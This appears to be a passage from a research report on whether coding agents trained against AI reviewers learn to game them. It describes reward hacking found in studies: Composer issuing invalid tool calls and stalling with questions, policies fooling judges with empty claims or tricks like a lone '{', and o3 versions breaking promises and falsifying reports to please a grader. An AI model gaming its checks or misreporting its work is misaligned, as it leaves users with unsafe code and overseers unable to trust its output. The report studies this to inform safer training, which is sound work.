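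The judge's instructions strongly affected its verdicts. With a strict instruction, Llama-3.1-8B was slightly too harsh, with a gap of −0.11. Changing one word to make the instruction lenient raised the gap to 0.72 on the same programs. Having the judge commit to its own solution first narrowed Qwen3-8B's gap to 0.23, but it made Qwen3-1.7B a worse judge, because a model that can't solve the problem isn't helped by its own wrong answer. These are small models, and the gap for a commercial reviewer could be very different.

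*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly for a high score on an imperfect measure, for example by choosing from more candidates, must eventually reduce true quality, even if it helps at first.

In these cases, the pressure selects flawed programs that the model was already writing occasionally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about training against a fixed set of tests with gaps in its coverage. A team could therefore learn something about its risk in advance by looking at the flaws its agent already produces and checking which ones the reviewer scores highly. If a team uses the same reviewer to pick the candidate and to approve the merge, the second verdict adds very little, because the candidate was chosen for that reviewer's approval.

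### Lessons that outlast the review

With the first two routes, the reviewer's influence ends when the change merges, but memory extends it to later tasks. GitHub (2026) released a preview of Copilot's memory in January. In March, it announced that memory would be on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers, who could opt out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

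In GitHub's own example, Copilot's reviewer finds that a pull request changes the same version number in three files. It stores a memory that the three must match, with references to the relevant lines. When the coding agent later changes one of the files, it reads the memory and updates the others. Copilot loads a repository's most recent memories at the start of each session, and its agents check the cited lines before relying on a memory. Memories expire after 28 days, but an agent that finds one useful can store it again with a new date, so it can last much longer.

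In a randomised comparison, GitHub (2026) found that developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. GitHub presents this as a gain in value to developers, and much of it probably is, since knowing a project's conventions makes an agent more useful. But the merge rate measures approval, so it would rise whether memory helped the agent write better code or avoid whatever its reviewers tend to notice.

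GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code, and its agents caught them in every test. But checking memories against the code doesn't filter out accurate notes about bad practices. For example, "This project checks upload paths with `startswith`" would pass because the cited lines would show exactly that, and a reviewer that shares the memory might mistake the faulty check for a convention.

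Many teams keep such lessons in an instruction file instead. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a file that grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in about a month. Most of the new rules were general instructions based on accepted review comments. One rule requires developers to add every new internal network client to a security allowlist. Of the 18 rules, 7 came from human reviewers, 4 from automated reviewers, 3 from failures in production and 4 from discoveries by the agents or their users. The rules from automated reviewers concerned formatting and style.

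Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine types of mistake and saw none of them recur in 74 opportunities. Their table shows that, for each type, they counted every session after the rule was added as an opportunity, even if nobody wrote the relevant kind of code in it. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code, and there was no comparison group without the rules. The file plausibly works, but these results aren't enough to tell how well.

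A rule can also differ from the comment it came from. At GA technologies, a Japanese company, a model extracts rules from human review comments, and an AI reviewer applies them before developers open a pull request. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) followed 464 of these rules for up to 65 days. The reviewer cited 259 of them at least once, and 94 led to a recorded code change. The researchers then compared 12 of the rules with the original discussions, clause by clause. Of 56 clauses, only 2 appeared explicitly in a discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a person had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. So much of what persists in the rules may be the extracting model's own idea of good code, and you can't detect that by counting how often the reviewer cites a rule.

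Merged code influences what agents write later. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and that his team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the resulting code. They later wrote general principles into the repository and set background agents to find and correct deviations. That works for patterns someone has recognised as bad. But if the faulty path check is merged, nobody has noticed the fault, and the next agent that needs a path check has an approved example to copy.

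Reviewers also learn from the people they review. Bugbot is an AI reviewer from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Michael Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot draws candidate rules from developers' votes and replies, and from problems that it missed but human reviewers raised. It promotes rules that do well and can disable a rule that draws consistently negative reactions. Bugbot therefore tends to catch more after humans comment on problems it missed, and to object less after developers downvote its comments.

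Cursor judges Bugbot by how often developers resolve the bugs it reports before merging, and treats the remaining reports as false positives. But developers also reject valid comments, as they did with CodeRabbit's. A reviewer that learns from a team's reactions may stop giving a correct warning because the team finds it inconvenient. The false approval rate could then rise even though the coding agent hadn't changed.

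### Training on what users keep

Cursor also describes the fourth route in unusual detail. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards, calculates new weights and tests the updated model. If the tests show no serious regressions, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

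The speed allows each update to use data from the model being updated, or one very close to it. The company says older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%.

These rewards come from people, but the verdicts of an AI reviewer that controls merging could still affect the model's weights indirectly, because code the reviewer rejects is less likely to stay in the codebase.

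Composer found two ways to earn reward without doing the work. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and it was never penalized for failing them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other hack was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and its rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

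Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more things to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, with no check outside the benchmark. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack in effect serves as a bug report.

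This argument works well for failures that get in the user's way. Both of Composer's hacks did, because a model that breaks its own tools or keeps asking questions isn't finishing the job. But monitoring caught the second hack, and Cursor doesn't say that user complaints exposed either one.

Cursor's argument fails for flaws that users don't notice. Someone who asks for a file-upload feature and gets the faulty path check will see uploads working and probably keep the edit, so the faulty version gets the same reward as a correct one. It could even get more if the correct version takes longer to write or rejects a file that the user expected to open. The argument depends on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want". Users want secure code, but they can only react to the security flaws they know about.

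Timing makes this worse, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an attacker finds the flaw 30 days later, Cursor could have released as many as 144 newer versions, and nothing in the process it describes would connect the attack to the original edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging the finished result instead of a single edit. That should produce better feedback about whether a feature works, but users could still miss a security hole in it.

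People sometimes merge code with very little scrutiny, so a merge isn't necessarily a stricter signal than a user's immediate reaction. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' attempts to make software on GitHub run faster. In the repositories most willing to accept agents' work, 96% of Codex's performance fixes were merged, and 97% of the merged fixes had no third-party review. In one repository, the owner merged a Copilot fix after 18 minutes without a comment.

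The acceptance rate also depended heavily on the repository's history with the agent. It was 37% in repositories where the agent had never submitted anything and 70% in those that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Some of that difference may be because the agent does better work on familiar projects. But a company that rewarded its model equally for every merge would partly be rewarding it for working in repositories that accept its pull requests more readily.

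A training signal for hidden flaws would have to come from later events, such as a security fix to the same lines or a report from an outside researcher. There may be too few such cases to train on. The Airbnb study had only 40, and Cursor says its own signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress.

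## What reinforcement learning does to a policy graded by an AI judge

An AI judge can score every attempt within seconds, so it is tempting to use one instead of waiting for security flaws to be found. Most experiments on training against such judges use maths, medical or science questions rather than pull requests, because researchers have better ways to check those answers independently.

### How a group of scores becomes an update

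Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a group of answers to the same task, often eight, and the judge scores each one. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

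Suppose a coding agent attempts the file-upload fix eight times. The judge scores two attempts 1 and the other six 0, so the mean is 0.25. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.62, and each rejected one gets about −0.54.

The advantages depend only on score differences within the group. If the judge gives all eight attempts the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, whether they were all excellent or all unsafe.

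The policy doesn't need to know how the judge works to find its flaws. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough for a policy to find a flaw in an automatic checker, even without access to the checker's code.

### Why training can climb the judge's bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

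score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the credit a judge gives for features that don't make the answer better, such as length or self-praise. Because bias is systematic, its effects add up over many groups, while random noise mostly cancels out. Credit for true quality also adds up, which is why training against a judge often improves a model.

Suppose all eight attempts at the upload fix contain the faulty `startswith` check, and each deserves a score of 0.6. Two also include a comment saying that the code follows security best practice, and the judge adds 0.2 to their scores. Those two get an advantage of +1.62 and the others get −0.54, the same as if the judge had accepted two and rejected six. Training makes the comment more common but does not fix the flaw. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, a bonus of only 0.02 would produce the same advantages if there were no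 noise. A small bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect on training when the attempts are otherwise equally good.

Nobody can observe true quality directly outside an example like this, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built a judge with a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and medical conversations. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that task. The same model checked each answer for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. The researchers recorded the score with and without the bonus.

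The experiments covered four features in each of the two domains. In six of the eight combinations, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The table shows how the resulting models did on a separate benchmark in each domain. A dash means that no hacking emerged for that combination.

| Training | Instruction following (IFBench) | Medical (HealthBench) |
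|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The self-praise bonus left both models worse than they were before training. The researchers added the bonus deliberately, and 0.5 is large, so these results don't show how often real judges have a bias this strong.

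The hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began early when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and late when the feature was rarer in good answers, as self-praise was. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. The pattern is tentative because there were only six such runs. If it holds for code, a judge's bias toward extra tests or tidy comments would be among the first that an agent exploited, because good changes often have those too.

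### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy won't exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict, before training began, which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges decided whether a policy's answer to a maths problem matched the correct answer. Some judges of this kind accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

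A policy can only learn such a trick if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues call the first rate propensity. The other is the judge's false-positive rate for that trick, which corresponds to a reviewer's false approval rate for one type of flaw. Exposure is the product of the two:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Each training step in the study covered 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 answers. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers merely boast that its advanced algorithms have produced the correct answer, and the judge accepts 60% of them. Another 0.5% say that the answer follows from some theorems, without giving any working, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The expected numbers of rewarded answers per step are

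- boasts: 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1
- theorem claims: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2

The judge is worse at spotting the theorem claims than the boasting, but the policy collects rewards for boasting more than twice as often as for theorem claims. In a run with nearly identical figures, the policy learned to boast by step 60 and never learned to make the theorem claims.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such tricks by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 types in the study. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by tricks. They varied how often each trick appeared, so that the most common tricks weren't always the ones the judge accepted most. In three control runs without this fine-tuning on tricks, the policy never exploited the judge.

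Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs, including the controls, with seven judges. They counted a trick as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and got past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The trick with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited in all 12, while the trick with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6. In 5 of the 12, the first trick exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

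The false-positive rate is still a useful warning. When one trick was exploited and another wasn't, the false-positive rate ranked the exploited one higher about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure's main advantage is in predicting which trick comes first.

Exposure also roughly predicts when a trick takes hold. In the main runs, which lasted 300 steps, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a trick before the trick took hold, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step took hold in these runs, but rarer tricks might take hold in a longer run.

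Seeding a quarter of the training data is far from normal practice, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. Exposure predicted which trick won in all six. The result therefore depends less on heavy seeding, but the researchers still chose which tricks to put in the data.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit during training. One judge was a version of another with extra training in checking answers. It graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. A benchmark of ordinary answers can't reveal this weakness because it contains almost no lone brackets.

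Patching one flaw delayed the policy's exploitation of the judge only briefly. In two runs, the researchers blocked the trick that the policy had previously settled on, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In two other runs, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still settled on its original trick.

A policy that learns one trick for fooling the judge may later switch to another that works more often. In one run, "{" took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. Once most responses in a group are "{", the group's mean score is close to 0.69, so only a response that the judge accepts more often can beat the mean on average.

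A policy that already cheats often can learn to cheat on almost every answer with little training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs that started from such a policy. At the start, an automatic checker accepted 69.5% of the policy's answers but 30.5% were correct, so more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. After 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4%, and the share of all answers that were correct had fallen to 2.2%.

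### Why the exploits appeared only on hard problems

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries before training. The policy never exploited the judge on easy problems, even when a trick had high exposure. GRPO's advantage formula explains much of the difference.

If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

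√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If one of eight answers is accepted, its advantage is 2.47. If four are accepted, each of them gets 0.94, and if seven are, each gets 0.35. A successful trick therefore gets the largest advantage when honest attempts keep failing. Early in training, the judges that the policy later exploited accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on the hard problems.

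A trick must also do better than the policy's usual answers. Its expected advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where *a* is how often the judge accepts the trick. The boasts in the earlier example have *a* = 0.60. On hard problems, where *q* is about 0.21, their expected advantage is +0.96, so they spread. On easy problems, where *q* is about 0.64, it is −0.08, and training slowly removes them. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, the result separated exploited from unexploited tricks slightly better than exposure did, largely because it recognised that many tricks don't pay on easy problems.

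The explanation fits an example in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of problems the policy solved on its first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a false positive that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too low. The hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' study came partly from different sources, though, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

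The same condition should apply to code. Suppose a reviewer approves 85% of an agent's attempts at a type of task. Training would make a flaw rarer if the reviewer approves 60% of the attempts containing it, and more common if the reviewer approves 95% of them. Training for approval can therefore improve an agent's code where the reviewer is good at catching flaws while making it worse where the reviewer tends to miss them. If average approval fell to 50%, because the agent moved to harder tasks or the reviewer started rejecting more correct code, the flaw with 60% approval would also become more common.

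False alarms can also distort an agent's work even when the reviewer catches every real flaw. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected all answers written in English, even correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the actual task, so the false alarms mainly delayed them, but both had also picked up a pointless habit. A coding agent whose reviewer objected to a harmless code pattern would probably learn to avoid or disguise it.

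### Flaws that nobody planted

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked every criterion as met or unmet, and the answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They did not add a bias to the judge, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did, or teach the policy how to exploit it, as Lyu and colleagues did.

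In two of the four main runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, and in the other two it was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used to train the policy.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply in both domains, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, the researchers counted those that all three panel models marked as unmet.

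| Judge used in training | Medical: new credits rejected by the panel | Science: new credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the GPT-4o-mini runs, the policy was therefore mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. GPT-4o-mini had given undeserved credit in only about 10% of its judgments of the untrained policy's medical answers, so an audit before training would have greatly understated the problem.

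Scores on HealthBench, which the policy hadn't trained on, agreed with the panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. They kept most or all of their gains when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in undeserved credit as the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

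The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier, so it could not be used to tell when the panel's score had begun to fall. The researchers found one sign of that peak that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. That likelihood stopped improving at about the time the panel's score peaked.

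The judges made ordinary mistakes. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In others, the judge gave credit for a point the answer only hinted at, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the proportion of each type was similar. A code reviewer makes much the same mistake if it sees a path check and doesn't test whether the check works.

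Some problems remained even with a better judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

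Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. They didn't test this by changing the weights. If they are right, this is a problem for code review, because security depends heavily on what code doesn't allow. Writing a criterion that requires a path check is much easier than listing every way the check can fail.

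The panel is also made up of models, so it may share some of the judges' mistakes. It agreed with human experts about as much as human experts agree with each other in other studies. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Other work confirms that policies can find a judge's flaws without help. In the *Checking the Checkers* experiments, a policy discovered a judge's false positives, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on maths problems. Most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. *Gaia2* (2026) gives an example closer to coding, in which an agent was trained to use software tools. It learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and made it accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

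Rubrics can also contain errors. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. Another model then tried to write a dishonest answer that would score well. On 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric, that answer broke the benchmark's honesty rules and still scored at least as high as an honest one.

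In one case, the evidence contained no trials testing whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The rubric gave full credit for saying that the probability was 0.0%, which a lack of trials doesn't show. The dishonest answer scored 100 and the honest one scored 36. The overall rates are uncertain, because changing only the model setup that checked for dishonesty moved one result from 33% to 76%. But a team that lets a model write its review rules faces the same risk, even if the reviewer applies them perfectly.

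### Answers that only claim to be correct

The clearest example of a policy learning to score well with its judge comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They first fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the rubric score. They then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

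One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented and derived everything, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. The excerpt contains no derivation, but the judge gave the answer full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75% of the model's answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit wherever the quoted text was missing or lacked content lowered it to 0.404.

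The same model gave both sets of scores, so much of the problem lay in how the researchers had asked it to grade. A judge that must point to evidence is harder to fool with an empty claim. Requiring evidence helps much less against faulty code that looks right, because a reviewer asked to quote evidence for a path check could quote the faulty `startswith` line.

The original rubric scores had also stopped being useful for training in 41% of groups. All eight answers in those groups got full marks, so training on the scores could not favor one answer over another.

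This behaviour was rare in the models trained by the researchers' own method, in which the model writes its own answers during the first stage and the teacher only indicates which words it would likely have used next. The search flagged 1.7% of their answers, and regrading lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the teacher's answers taught the baseline model to make claims about its own work, and that reinforcement learning then amplified this behaviour. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the teacher's answers may have raised the propensity, and the judge produced the false positives.

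In another run, the teacher was no longer instructed to maximise the score, only to write a complete answer using the rubric. The model still got credit without doing the work, but through a different exploit. It wrote outlines of what the reader should explain. Regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### How much of this applies to merge review

No published study appears to have trained a coding agent against an AI merge reviewer and then measured whether its code became safer, which is this report's main question. The closest studies each leave out something important.

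*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is the closest to ordinary development. Its developers trained a model to repair code and had GPT-OSS-120B judge the repairs, because most of the tasks had no environment in which to run the code. The share of tasks the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one set of tools and from 49.8% to 50.8% with another. Training on an AI judge's reward can evidently make a model better at writing working code, at least over the 40 to 50 steps used here. But the benchmark's tests measure correctness, so they wouldn't detect most new security holes.

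*SWE-RM* (2025) trained a model to score coding agents' work without running it. Agents trained with those scores solved three percentage points more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified than agents trained on test results. It also found that two scoring models can be almost equally good at picking the best of several candidates and still produce very different results when used in training. A team therefore can't assume that a reviewer that chooses well between patches would also be a good source of reward.

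Studies that do train for security usually rely on something other than a reviewer's verdict. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards code that passes its tests and subtracts a penalty for problems found by Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known risky patterns. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a learned model of vulnerabilities, which is closer to an AI reviewer. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer of diffs together with an attacker that deliberately hides weaknesses, so their results concern attacks rather than ordinary development.

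Whether the maths and rubric results would carry over depends on which of their conditions also hold in code review.

| Condition in the maths and rubric studies | Does it hold when training against a merge reviewer? |
|---|---|
| The policy gets scores for thousands of attempts | Yes, if a developer trains on verdicts; no, for a team that only uses a finished agent |
| The judge makes the same mistake on many tasks | Yes, as with the unsafe YAML loading that GPT-5.5 passed over |
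| The policy sometimes produces what the judge wrongly accepts | Yes, and without seeding, since coding models already write some insecure code |
| Honest attempts often fail | On hard tasks |
| The judge has a correct answer or a rubric for the task | Usually not |
| The judge can't run anything to check the answer | For some reviewers, while others can run code |
| The judge's score is the only reward | Usually not, because tests supply most of the reward |
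| An answer can earn credit with no useful content | Rarely, because the code has to build and pass its tests |

The most important difference from the maths studies is that code can be tested. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, running the code gives the most faithful reward for fixing software issues, and developers mostly use learned scores as a supplement. A maths judge can accept a lone "{" as a correct answer, but it would break a build. The faulty path check, however, builds, works for ordinary users and passes the agent's own test. Training against both tests and a reviewer would therefore probably produce fewer exploits than the maths studies found, but the remaining ones would look much more like good code.

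A merge reviewer also has a harder job than most of these judges because it has to work out for itself what a safe change would look like. The maths judges only had to compare an answer with the correct one, and some still accepted a bracket as an answer. Developers can change training to make a judge's errors harder to exploit, for example through rubric dropout or gradient regularisation, but those methods also need testing on code.

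The most reassuring result comes from training on tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two ways of training a model on short Python problems. One used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs, and the other used roughly a hundred per problem. After 400 steps, the model trained with more tests was only 0.2 percentage points better on unseen problems, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

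Rewarding some wrong code did almost no measurable harm there. One likely reason is that each gap in the tests affected only one problem, so exploiting it taught the model nothing that would earn rewards on others. An AI reviewer's blind spots, however, can carry over between repositories. If it overlooks unsafe YAML loading in one, it will probably overlook it in others, and an agent could repeatedly earn approval for the same flaw.

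## Whether coding agents aim at the task or at the check

An agent that repeatedly gets the faulty path check approved could be writing it for several reasons. The reason affects what the agent will do when the reviewer changes.

### Three explanations for the same diff

Suppose three agents each submit the faulty `startswith` check, and an AI reviewer approves all three changes.

- One agent has made an honest mistake. It didn't think of neighbouring folders such as `/srv/uploads-private`.
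- One agent has a habit. Its training rewarded checks like this, so it now writes them whenever a task involves file paths.
- One agent has worked out what the reviewer probably looks for. It expects any path check to pass, so it writes the easiest one.

The last agent is reward-seeking, meaning it chooses what to do based on what it expects its grader to reward. A grader is whatever scores the work, such as a test suite or an AI reviewer.

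Nobody can tell these agents apart from one diff. They should behave differently, though, when their training or the check changes.

| Observation | Honest mistake | Habit | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent before and after training that rewarded cheating | Little change | More of the same trick | More of any trick that fits the grader |
| Give it a new check with a different weakness | Same mistake | Old trick, even if it no longer works | New trick that suits the new check |
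| Teach it that the grader and the user want opposite things | No shift toward the grader | No shift toward the grader | Follows the grader |

Real agents may combine all three. The conflict between grader and user is the most informative test, because telling an agent more about its reviewer proves little. If you tell it that the reviewer now tests for neighbouring folders, even an honest agent will fix the path check, because it has learned something useful about the task.

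Most research on this question uses tests or automatic graders rather than AI reviewers. A trick that makes a test program report success would not work on a reviewer reading the code, so a narrow habit of cheating on tests might be harmless where merging depends on review. A general tendency to seek the grader's approval would be a problem whether tests or reviewers decide what is merged.

### How versions of o3 chose between grader and user

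Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research created this conflict artificially in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos and style guides, then trained copies of the model under study on them. They taught one copy that OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores for list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. They taught another copy the reverse.

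Both copies then wrote code. The researchers compared how often each used comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. A fixed habit of writing comprehensions would raise both rates and leave the gap near zero. The researchers reported most gaps in log-odds, which allow fairer comparisons when a style is already very common or very rare.

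The preferences were put into training documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised such a preference as a test and submitted code in the users' preferred style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. But it found that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, but the method might also be biased toward the grader. A constant bias would matter less for their main result, which compares versions of one model over time.

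That model was OpenAI's o3, tested at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that the researchers used as a control. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to any stated preference.

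The researchers also tested a more serious choice, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could then finish the coding task only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
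|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion changed its behavior little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. The late version apparently could keep its promise but usually did so only when it expected honesty to score well. Results were similar in a test that asked the model to falsify a report.

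The increase over training was clearest on short Python tasks and in the promise test. The increase was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ordinary programming exercises, where the model worked as an agent. Those exercises most closely match a coding agent's daily work, so the average over all 14 sets may overstate the increase in such work.

These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the 87% isn't a rate for any product. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. That was a course project, and it's unclear whether Olmo's training, its abilities or some detail of the replication explains the difference.

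Reading a model's reasoning can miss reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, the early and late versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

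### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually try to remove a bad habit by training on more varied tasks, so that the habit is no longer rewarded. But more variety could make reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, spread evenly over several types of task, and the check for each type has its own weakness. In 1% of its attempts at each type, the model uses a trick specific to that type. In 0.1% of all its attempts, it instead works out what the grader rewards and exploits that. Assume both approaches always succeed.

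With five types of task, there are 2,000 attempts at each, so a trick that works on only one type earns about 20 rewards and reasoning about the grader earns 10. With 50 types, there are only 200 attempts at each, so the trick earns about 2 rewards, while reasoning about the grader still earns 10 because it works on every type.

*Physics of RL* develops this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still become dominant by the end of training if the training tasks are varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it becomes dominant from those where it doesn't.

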